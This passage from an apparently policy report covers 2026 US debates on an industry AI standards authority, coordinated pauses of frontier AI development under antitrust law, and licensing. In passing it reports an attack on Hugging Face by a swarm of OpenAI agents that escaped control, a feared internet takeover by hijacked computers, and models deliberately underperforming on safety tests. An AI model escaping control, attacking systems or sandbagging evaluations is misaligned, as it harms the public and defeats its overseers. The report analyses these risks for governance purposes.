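The government had practical reasons to want a settled procedure. In June it had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, and OpenAI had made major changes to one of its own models before release at the government's request. Both companies protested that the demands were excessive. A regulator with known tests and a fixed timetable would at least have told them what to expect. Axios reports that officials publicly oppose anything like "an FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but privately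 admit that a completely hands-off approach would not work.

In mid-August officials presented the plan to Trump and, separately, to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg then criticised it in a phone call with Trump during the week of 17 August. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*, which relays Politico's reporting, cites a senior official who said Zuckerberg opposed the idea. But another person briefed on the call said Zuckerberg hadn't asked Trump to change course, and wanted only regulators who shared the president's light-touch approach.

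By early September the White House was choosing between two industry-run models, the FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's, according to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* (2026). The article presents this as part of a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after companies contact the administration. The timing fits that account but can't show that the contact caused the change, since many officials had opposed binding review from the start.

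On 14 September, Hadas Gold reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) that Hassabis's essay had prompted discussions between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI confirmed the work on a standards body the next day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would set up the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, uses the group's tentative name and reports that the companies gave up on federal oversight after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The authority's standards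 would cover pre-release tests, the reporting of safety incidents and the certification of outside auditors. These details come from unnamed sources, and Stan's outlet had not verified them independently. A news aggregator's claim that the companies formally launched a joint body in early October remains unconfirmed.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined, would be a forerunner of the Authority. Its members share safety practices and information about threats, but the Forum does not license, inspect or punish them. A body that certified auditors and set common testing rules would go considerably further, though it would begin with fewer companies.

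Certification could also establish who is qualified to audit a developer, which the Accord doesn't define. However, the Accord's signatories committed to hiring their auditors by 31 December 2026, and the Authority might not exist by then. In that case, the companies would have chosen their auditors before anyone could certify them, and the Authority would have to decide whether to reject a firm that one of its founders was already paying.

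| | FINRA | Hassabis's Standards Body | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Almost every firm that trades securities for the public | Nobody at first; later, every frontier model needs a pass before US deployment | Nobody; three companies are planning it |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC | The body writes them under federal oversight; approval procedure not specified | No government; internal procedure not disclosed |
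| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly industry | Not disclosed |
| What sanction exists | Fine, suspension or expulsion | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market | Not set out |
| Who hears appeals | The SEC, then a federal court | Not specified | Not set out |

The comparison with FINRA therefore overstates the planned Authority's power. FINRA's power comes from a law that makes membership compulsory and an agency that backs its decisions, and the Authority would have neither. It would be more like a trade association with technical standards, unless something outside it made those standards hard to ignore.

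Commercial pressure might push developers to get their models certified. Business customers could refuse to buy uncertified models, insurers could charge more to cover them, or a cloud provider could decline to host them. Film ratings carry weight in the United States largely because cinemas observe them, even though no law requires them to. But Google is both a planned founder and a large cloud provider, so it could penalise its competitors by refusing to host their uncertified models.

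### The five design questions

Nguyen and colleagues consider the FINRA model a reasonable starting point and think its success will depend on the details. They group the open questions under independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. They wrote in July, when federal supervision still seemed likely. Two of the three have worked on these problems in government, Nguyen as chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Tabassi as chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

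Independence would be difficult because the companies would pay for their own examiners. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid the agencies to rate their securities. The problem would probably be worse in AI than at FINRA, where more than 3,000 firms share the cost, so the regulator can lose one without much damage to its budget. If three AI companies funded the Authority equally, expelling one would cost it a third of its income.

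The article's remedy is to split the work into three functions with separate structures and finances. One organisation, funded only from outside the industry, would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that evaluators could compare results. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. As an example, the article pairs the research organisation RAND, which can handle classified material, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit that works on civil rights.

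The separation is sensible because an evaluator is less likely to soften a test that somebody else wrote. It does not remove all industry money, because the article also recommends multi-year funding from the companies, tied to access to their models, some of which would presumably pay for evaluations. Independence would then depend on how hard it was for a company to stop paying. Writing good specifications also requires people who have worked with frontier models, and a body funded by grants and public money would have trouble hiring them away from developers.

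Access has a similar weakness. A company now decides for each release whether outsiders may test the model, and usually requires a non-disclosure agreement. An evaluator whose report embarrasses the company might not be invited back. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit both access and money for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either, and want the access to include unreleased internal models. This would close much of the gap in Hassabis's proposal, but it asks more of the companies, because access to an unreleased model reveals their research plans as well as the model's dangers.

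Every version of the plan is affected by the shortage of qualified people. Expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into the private sector, where pay is higher. The article suggests scholarships in return for a period of service, stable careers for evaluators and rules on conflicts of interest, so that people don't use evaluation work mainly as a route to jobs at the companies. These measures would take years to produce experienced staff, while the three companies hoped to launch their Authority within a few months. In the meantime, the developers could lend engineers to build the shared infrastructure.

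National security is the biggest difference on the list between AI and finance. A successful test of a model's ability to attack a power grid might produce a finding that is itself a security asset, which an inspection of a broker's accounts has never done. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be an obvious target for spies. If it became too secretive, it could turn into an extension of the intelligence services without their usual safeguards. But if it avoided sensitive tests, the United States might learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary.

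Nguyen and colleagues would address this with a small group of intelligence officials with security clearance, who could share information about threats to improve the tests but wouldn't write them. Results would be divided into public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details about capabilities. The planned Authority would struggle to do the same without the government. Much of the knowledge needed to test for nuclear or biological dangers is classified, and Hassabis had counted on federal agencies and the National Laboratories to provide it. The companies could still send models to CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests them, but the Authority would have no right to see the results it depended on.

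Measurement may be the hardest of the five. A benchmark stops being useful when most models pass it, test results often come without a statement of uncertainty, and a certificate becomes outdated when the developer changes the model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a standards body should certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model. The body should also state that its early results are provisional.

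This advice doesn't fit well with Hassabis's plan for a test that a model must pass. A provisional measurement can justify further investigation or a warning, but it is weak ground for keeping a product off the market, especially if the developer can appeal to a federal agency and then to court. Certifying processes alone would have the same weakness as the Accord's audits, which a company with poor safeguards could pass. Independent specifications would help, since the company would no longer decide what counts as good enough. Regulators will probably need both kinds of evidence, and should attach the heaviest penalties to the few dangerous capabilities they can measure reliably.

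Frazier also rejects a single all-purpose regulator but divides the work differently. He would create several small private bodies, each specialising in one kind of risk and answering to an agency that knows the field. The cybersecurity body would report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the biological one to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the capability thresholds and a minimum standard for all the bodies. These agencies would be better-informed supervisors than the SEC, and competition between evaluators might improve their methods. Frazier admits that developers might try to choose the most lenient evaluator. A general-purpose model raises all of these risks, so its developer would need to satisfy several bodies before release. A specialised evaluator could also miss a danger that arises from a combination of the model's skills.

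### Speed and expertise against the lessons of finance

The case for self-regulation rests mainly on speed and expertise. Developers release new models every few months, while a federal agency can take years to write a rule. A private body can change a test without asking Congress and can pay salaries closer to those at the companies. Fortune (2026) adds the political argument that a scheme that was voluntary at first, funded by the companies and kept at some distance from the government was the kind most likely to win Trump's approval. That was plausible in July, but the administration then failed to agree even on such a scheme.

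In September 2026, the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* by Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official. Financial history gives this conclusion some support. Congress had to strengthen the SEC in 1975 because self-regulation was not enough, and credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers they assessed, lost public trust in 2008. Fortune reports that self-regulatory bodies suffer from at least the appearance of conflicts of interest, and names Senator Elizabeth Warren as a persistent critic of FINRA.

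FINRA is not purely self-regulatory, however, because the SEC supervises it and is partly responsible for its failures and successes. FINRA's record therefore can't show how an industry body would perform without a public supervisor. It does suggest that legislators found they needed public supervision after experience with too little of it, so creating a private Authority would mean taking a risk on an arrangement that the securities industry no longer uses.

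Steele objects in his title to self-regulation as a replacement, and supporters of a federally supervised body may largely agree with him on that point. In Hassabis's design, the industry supplies money and technical knowledge and the government can eventually enforce the result, but the companies' September plan no longer includes the government. The three developers might answer that they asked for supervision and did not get it, and that common standards now are better than waiting for a law. That answer is fair if they keep asking for the law. If the Authority is used to argue that no law is necessary, the public could be worse off than with no Authority, because legislators would believe that someone was already dealing with the problem.

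Public access to the results would make it easier to tell which is happening. On the Lawfare podcast, Nguyen argued for independent evaluation that gives developers, governments and the public a more equal share of the information. A private Authority would need no new legal power to publish its tests, its members' results and its reasons for certifying an auditor. Outsiders could then see whether it ever finds against a founder.

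### Who defines "frontier", and who accepts the definition

How the Authority defines a frontier model would affect competition more than most of its other decisions. In Hassabis's proposal, the Standards Body chooses the benchmarks and scores used in the definition, so a body funded mainly by the leading developers would decide which of their competitors face the same review. A high threshold would spare small companies the expense, but a lower one could subject a fast-growing rival to review before it has the staff and lawyers to handle it, and the established companies could defend the lower threshold as caution.

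It also matters whether the threshold changes over time. If it rises as the best models improve, only the leading developers will ever face review, and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might become exempt simply because newer models were better. If it stays fixed at a dangerous level of capability, more developers will cross it as the technology spreads, including universities and start-ups. A fixed threshold makes more sense for safety, because a dangerous capability remains dangerous after newer models surpass it. But the review would then need to become much cheaper over time, or it would burden the developers that Hassabis wants to exempt.

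He suggests that companies will welcome the Frontier Lab label because it "would carry significant prestige". They may while the review is voluntary. Once a failed test can block a release, a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to score slightly below it, and evaluators would have to look for models that deliberately underperform.

The most visible objection comes from Meta. In an August essay, also reported by Mint, Zuckerberg warned that holding a model back for even a month would seriously endanger the American lead over China. Hassabis proposed reviews of up to a month, but the actual delay could be shorter if a company let outsiders test a nearly finished model while its own staff completed their checks. A developer that changes its model in the final weeks would then have to either freeze it early or accept that the reviewers had tested a slightly different version.

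Meta also has a commercial reason to object. It has released open-weight models, whereas the flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are closed. Nobody can recall open weights, so evaluators have good reason to test such models more strictly before release, and Meta will see the resulting rule as one written by its competitors. Hassabis tried to meet this concern by giving open-source representatives seats on the board, but no such seats have been announced for the planned Authority.

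Ashley Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, reports from an unnamed source that Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the Accord at a state dinner the week before the signing. Meta thus helped shape an alternative in which each company sets its own controls, only days after three of its competitors' plan for a common body became public. All three competitors also signed the Accord. The Accord's regular meetings on standards could help the Authority bring in Meta, xAI and Nvidia, or those companies could argue that the meetings make a separate Authority unnecessary.

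Developers outside the United States have even less influence over the design. Hassabis's framework would apply to frontier models from any country, but an American regulator could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing its model's weights online. The rule would have to apply instead to the American companies that host or sell the model. These companies would lose business to foreign hosts unless other governments adopted the same test.

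Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start, and pay for assessments of privacy and other rights as well as the dangers that worry companies and security agencies. Stan notes that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September, two days before the report on the Authority.

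Removing the US government from the plan has mixed effects abroad. Foreign officials may find it easier to join a technical body that does not answer to the US government and its intelligence services. But they would have no American regulator to negotiate with, and no assurance that a company would accept a finding it disliked. A European or Korean authority could still adopt the Authority's tests as one way to satisfy its own law, which would give private standards legal force without leaving the final decision to the companies. Foreign regulators would then need the right to see the test results and to reject a standard that was too weak.

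## Agreements between competitors to slow development, and competition law

Hassabis suggested in July 2026 that a standards body might one day coordinate a slowdown, but he did not discuss whether rival companies may lawfully agree to one. The question became pressing on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the leading developers to improve their models more slowly. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a joint slowdown looks like that kind of agreement.

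### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI systems have begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he believes has made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

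He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm it, not that companies halt training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models are capable enough to do so, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

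In Amodei's first step, each company would give ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei concedes that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets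 to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for an agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Only the first step has produced firm commitments. Anthropic adopted it unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would not reduce the risk from internal models. Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

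Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative, reports that one of them is the consulting firm Accenture and that Anthropic is paying it $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture has much the same reason to please its client as an auditor under the White House Accord. Amodei also writes that the Accord "advocated similar steps", which is a generous reading because the Accord does not give its auditors a permanent place inside the company or access to everything an employee can see.

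The most important opponent of a slowdown was President Trump, who said "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Mark Zuckerberg, who did not endorse the call, responded that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. This argument works better for faults that harm the buyer than for those that harm others, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

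Amodei's essay followed "Pacing the Frontier", an employees' letter from the end of July. More than 1,100 people at frontier developers signed it, including Amodei, other co-founders and several chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists the main criticisms, including that the signatories were naive about China and that the industry was asking the government to stop work it could stop itself. The second criticism overlooks that a company might want to stop only if its competitors do.

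### Why each company might race anyway

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or to race to release the next model. The hypothetical payoffs below rank how good each outcome is for a company, counting its profits and its share of the damage if something goes badly wrong. A's payoff comes first.

| Hypothetical payoffs (A, B) | B slows down | B races to release |
|---|---|---|
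| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races to release** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies prefer a joint slowdown to any other outcome. But if A slows down and B does not, A loses its customers and still faces the danger from B's model. Suppose A values a joint slowdown at 4, racing while B slows down at 3, both companies racing at 1, and slowing down alone at 0. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Slowing down is better only if *p* is more than one half. A company that would gladly slow down may therefore race because it doubts that its competitor will slow down, and the competitor may reason the same way. Embedded evaluators could solve this problem by giving each company good reason to believe the other is slowing down.

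They would not be enough if the prize for winning were larger. If the 3 in the table were a 5, A would do better by racing whatever B did. A would then keep the agreement only if it expected a penalty for breaking it, or expected B to notice soon enough to start racing too. The size of the winner's advantage therefore matters a great deal in the dispute, and a politician who says that the winner takes everything makes an agreement harder to reach.

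The New Indian Express applies a more elaborate model of this kind, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, to Amodei's essay. In one of the model's four cases, both sides want to pause but fear betrayal, as in the table. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei sees China as such a laggard and proposes keeping advanced chips from its developers. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting once it fears a catastrophe more, and a chip shortage does not have that effect. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it gives Amodei a reason to put more weight on sharing evidence of danger with Beijing, which he covers in one sentence.

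Verification is also difficult. Amodei offers the SALT agreements as a model for a speed limit, but satellites could count the missiles those agreements limited. A data centre that is training a successor model looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. An evaluator who works inside the company can tell the difference, so verification is much less of a problem between companies that admit evaluators than between countries that don't. But even an evaluator inside the company needs something to measure, and on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. A trigger such as failing a specified test avoids part of this problem, because evaluators don't have to measure the overall rate of progress.

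### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The best-developed scheme built around such a trigger is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes its steps and the legal risks. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish the related research. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate the capability, add safeguards, and resume only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

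The scheme has four versions, which differ in what would make a company comply. In the voluntary version, developers promise nothing, and only public pressure would make them pause. The legal risk is low because each company decides alone. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training, and Anthropic later delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A company can make this kind of decision without its competitors' agreement, but doing so gives them no reason to wait.

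Under a pausing agreement, developers contract with each other to commission a third party to run the tests, to notify each other of a failure, and to pause when the contract requires it. If a company broke the contract, the others could in principle sue it. But this version carries the greatest legal risk, because competitors have agreed in writing to restrict their output. A court that found the contract unlawful would also refuse to enforce it.

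In a third version, developers contract separately with the same auditor instead of with each other. Each promises to pause if its own model fails the auditor's tests or if the auditor reports that a competitor's model has failed. An independent auditor with objective tests would strengthen the companies' defence, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product, and Felstead thinks the arrangement could function like a coordinated restraint. American courts have long been willing to find a conspiracy among competitors who each deal only with a common intermediary, if there is evidence that they knew of and relied on one another's promises, and these contracts would be that evidence.

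In the last version, a law or regulation requires the pause. The state enforces it, even against unwilling companies, and a company that complies does not violate antitrust law by doing so.

Felstead (2026) returns to the scheme in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and identifies the central difficulty with the contractual versions. A plaintiff would use the same commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defection that would make a pause work to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

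### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A court therefore first looks for an agreement. The agreement can be unwritten, but parallel conduct alone is not enough. For example, Google and OpenAI have not conspired if Google delays a model because it has seen OpenAI delay one.

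Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, or *per se*, without hearing the companies' reasons, because experience has shown that these agreements are nearly always harmful. The usual examples are fixing prices, dividing up markets and restricting output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. The choice of standard could decide whether a pause is legal, because a court that classed the pause as a plain restriction of output would find it illegal however dangerous the model was.

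Companies could ask for the more lenient treatment. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court declined to treat an output restriction as automatically illegal, because a sports league cannot exist unless competing teams agree on some rules. Developers might similarly argue that the world will not accept frontier AI without common safety limits. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports a stronger view from David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, that agreements to prevent catastrophe increase output and promote competition. In his view, they are also protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows restrictions that a legitimate joint activity reasonably needs.

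Even under the rule of reason, a court might find an agreement between competitors to slow development unlawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might view a monitored pause with a clear trigger more favourably, because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. This is plausible, but no court has ruled on the question, so a company's lawyers must base their advice on existing cases.

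Congress has relaxed antitrust law for joint research and standards-setting through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the Act, courts judge research joint ventures and the work of standards development organisations by the rule of reason, and organisers who notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The Act covers testing and the exchange of research data, but it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of a product, so it probably does not cover a pause. It protects standards bodies only if they have open, balanced procedures and a right of appeal, so a standards authority that three developers ran in private would have trouble qualifying. The protection for standards bodies does not extend to the companies taking part.

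A company that is unsure whether an agreement would break competition law can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department replies that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. A favourable letter gives limited protection, because the department can change its mind and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off.

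General guidance is missing too. In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for groups holding no more than 20% of a market or facing at least three comparable independent research efforts. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, they opened a public inquiry on a replacement in February 2026 but had issued none by July. The old safety zones would have done little to help the largest AI developers, whose combined share of the frontier is far too high.

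### Europe's prohibition and its exemption

An American waiver would not exempt companies from competition law abroad. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition in the EU, and it can apply to American companies that sell there. A pact to slow AI development closely fits one of the article's examples, agreements to limit or control "production, markets, technical development, or investment".

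Unlike the American *per se* rule, Article 101 lets companies try to justify any kind of agreement. Its third paragraph exempts an agreement that meets four conditions: it must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress; consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit; the restrictions must be indispensable; and it must not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. Companies must judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and they bear the burden of proof if it is challenged.

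A short delay while developers repair a specific danger could meet the first two conditions, since safer models are arguably a form of technical progress that benefits users. The companies would find it harder to show that they needed an agreement when each could have delayed its own release. They could cite the payoff table to argue that a company that waits alone may lose its market without making anyone safer. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a pause works best when every leading developer joins, which would leave little competition in new capabilities. The companies would have to show that they still competed on price, reliability and the uses of existing models.

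Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield described the tension between competition law and cooperation on AI safety in *AI and Antitrust* (2021), several years before any developer proposed a joint slowdown. The European Commission has since fined carmakers about $1 billion, Clubic reports, because they had worked together on cleaning exhaust gases and agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could make the same mistake if they agreed on a safety standard and also agreed not to exceed it. An agreement that set only a minimum standard would be much easier to defend.

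### Sharing incidents, adopting a test, delaying a release

Sharing data about safety incidents is the easiest of these to defend in both systems. If one developer's agents escape from a test environment, competitors who know how it happened can fix the same flaw in their own. The closest American precedent is cybersecurity. In a 2014 policy statement the agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Congress added an exemption for it the following year. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement dealt with threat signatures and defensive measures, and did not necessarily resolve questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. A developer should therefore describe the fault and the repair, but not the repaired model's release date or price.

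The companies also have to be careful about what competitors can infer from the data. A competitor with access to an unreleased model may learn how far ahead its owner is. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used publicly released ones. This kept the legal risk low, but the tests could not catch problems before release.

Adopting a common test is usually lawful as well, because a shared standard lets customers compare products and spares each company from writing its own. The risk depends on who chooses the test and what happens to a model that fails. A developer that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when its competitors' models pass. The European Commission's guidelines treat a standard as normally harmless when anyone may take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent and nobody has to comply. The planned standards authority could meet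 those conditions as long as it only publishes tests. If its members also promised each other not to release a model that failed, the test would become part of an agreement on output.

Agreeing to delay a release carries the most legal risk of the three. Two developers that promise each other to hold back a model until March have plainly restricted output, and a US court could condemn the agreement outright. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have weakened their own position by talking about slowing down. He thinks they could have proposed to develop safety protocols together, with later releases as a consequence. His advice is sound for a company that really is working on protocols, but if the companies had also agreed on dates, a court would look at what they agreed, not just at what they called it.

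A lawsuit filed within nine days of Amodei's essay accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development in a way that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Public statements that pacing is a good idea are weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when OpenAI and Anthropic continue to release models. But defending such a case can be expensive even for companies that win, and Felstead expects the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages to deter some lawful cooperation too.

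OpenAI's charter contains a much older promise of this kind. It commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, if that project shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a competitor without the competitor's consent, so carrying out the clause might require an agreement that breaches section 1.

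### The argument over an exemption

Three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety. He compared the work to safety cooperation between airlines, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. His position conflicts only partly with Amodei's, because the three companies' talks appear to have concerned safety cooperation in general, most of which existing law allows, whereas Amodei wanted to discuss limits on the pace of development. However, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

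Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption. He suspected the companies of seeking protection from challengers: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." His predecessor Lina Khan and the former antitrust chief Jonathan Kanter, who served under a Democratic president, also doubted the need for an exemption. Kanter argued that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel.

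The Justice Department has been more inviting. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, also considers existing law sufficient, but he said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". The department is reportedly considering updated guidance. The debate was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

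Ferguson's warning is serious, but whether a slowdown protects the leading companies from competition depends on its design. If only the leaders slow down, their challengers gain time to catch up. If everyone must stop at the same point, nobody can overtake the leaders with a better model. If a law also imposes heavy fixed costs on every developer, small companies may have to stop developing frontier models. An exemption should therefore not let the leading companies decide which competitors the limits cover, and it should end on a set date unless Congress renews it.

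The leading legislative proposal, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report that it had been added to the annual defence bill. The proposal is far narrower than a waiver for agreements to slow development, and would mainly give companies certainty about the kind of cooperation that was already least likely to breach competition law.

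Felstead would go further and amend the research statute so that companies could pause together after a specific safety trigger. The agreement would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. He also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, under which the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and give the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Using section 708 might not require new legislation, but the president would have to want the agreement, and Trump has said he does not want a slowdown.

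### A pause ordered by government

A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold, they would be obeying the law and would not need to agree with each other. A statute would also reach companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily, which is why Amodei calls regulation the most effective method of pacing. He still wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

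The second essay, published at the end of November, outlines such legislation. It calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an unfriendly blog post, summarises the plan as letting the government block a model's training or internal use, as well as its release, after a defined administrative process. That power would cover the stage at which OpenAI lost control of its agents. The post suggests that Anthropic would benefit through evaluators with financial or personal ties to the company and its founders. Congress could largely meet this objection, and keep the power to block, by letting a public agency choose and pay the evaluators.

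The critic thezvi, who takes the dangers more seriously than Amodei does, finds Anthropic's record mixed. In October a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress became public. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi considers the bill not clearly better than no law at all, given how much state law it would have overridden. Another critic, Nathan Calvin, is cited in the post as complaining that the bill seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a model. He also objected that Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risks were acceptable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also by thezvi, reports that by late November Amodei was presenting his principles as a minimum and opposing a broad override of state law. A company can reasonably refuse to stop alone and still ask for a law that stops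 everyone. But the value of that law depends on how much evidence an official needs before ordering a pause, and a developer's draft is a poor guide to how much to require.

An American statute would still cover only developers under American jurisdiction. Extending the pause to Chinese companies would require an agreement between governments or an international body with the power to order a pause. A pause negotiated by governments would also be easier to defend to competition authorities than one negotiated by companies, because each state could impose the limit by law and developers would not have to make promises to their competitors.

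## Licences for developers and for private verifiers

A government can stop a dangerous model only if it knows that someone is building it. In medicine, aviation and nuclear power, governments learn of new projects because companies legally need a licence to go ahead. A state could license AI developers in the same way. It could also license private firms to check the developers, which is closer to what American legislators have chosen so far.

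### Licensing the developer

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They called self-regulation an important first step, but argued that governments would have to set standards and make companies comply. Licences for frontier models were among the options they considered.

In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a legislative framework for licensing AI developers. It covered sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A developer would apply to an independent oversight body and register information about its model. To hold a licence, it would have to run programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, but the short framework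 did not include conditions for revoking a licence.

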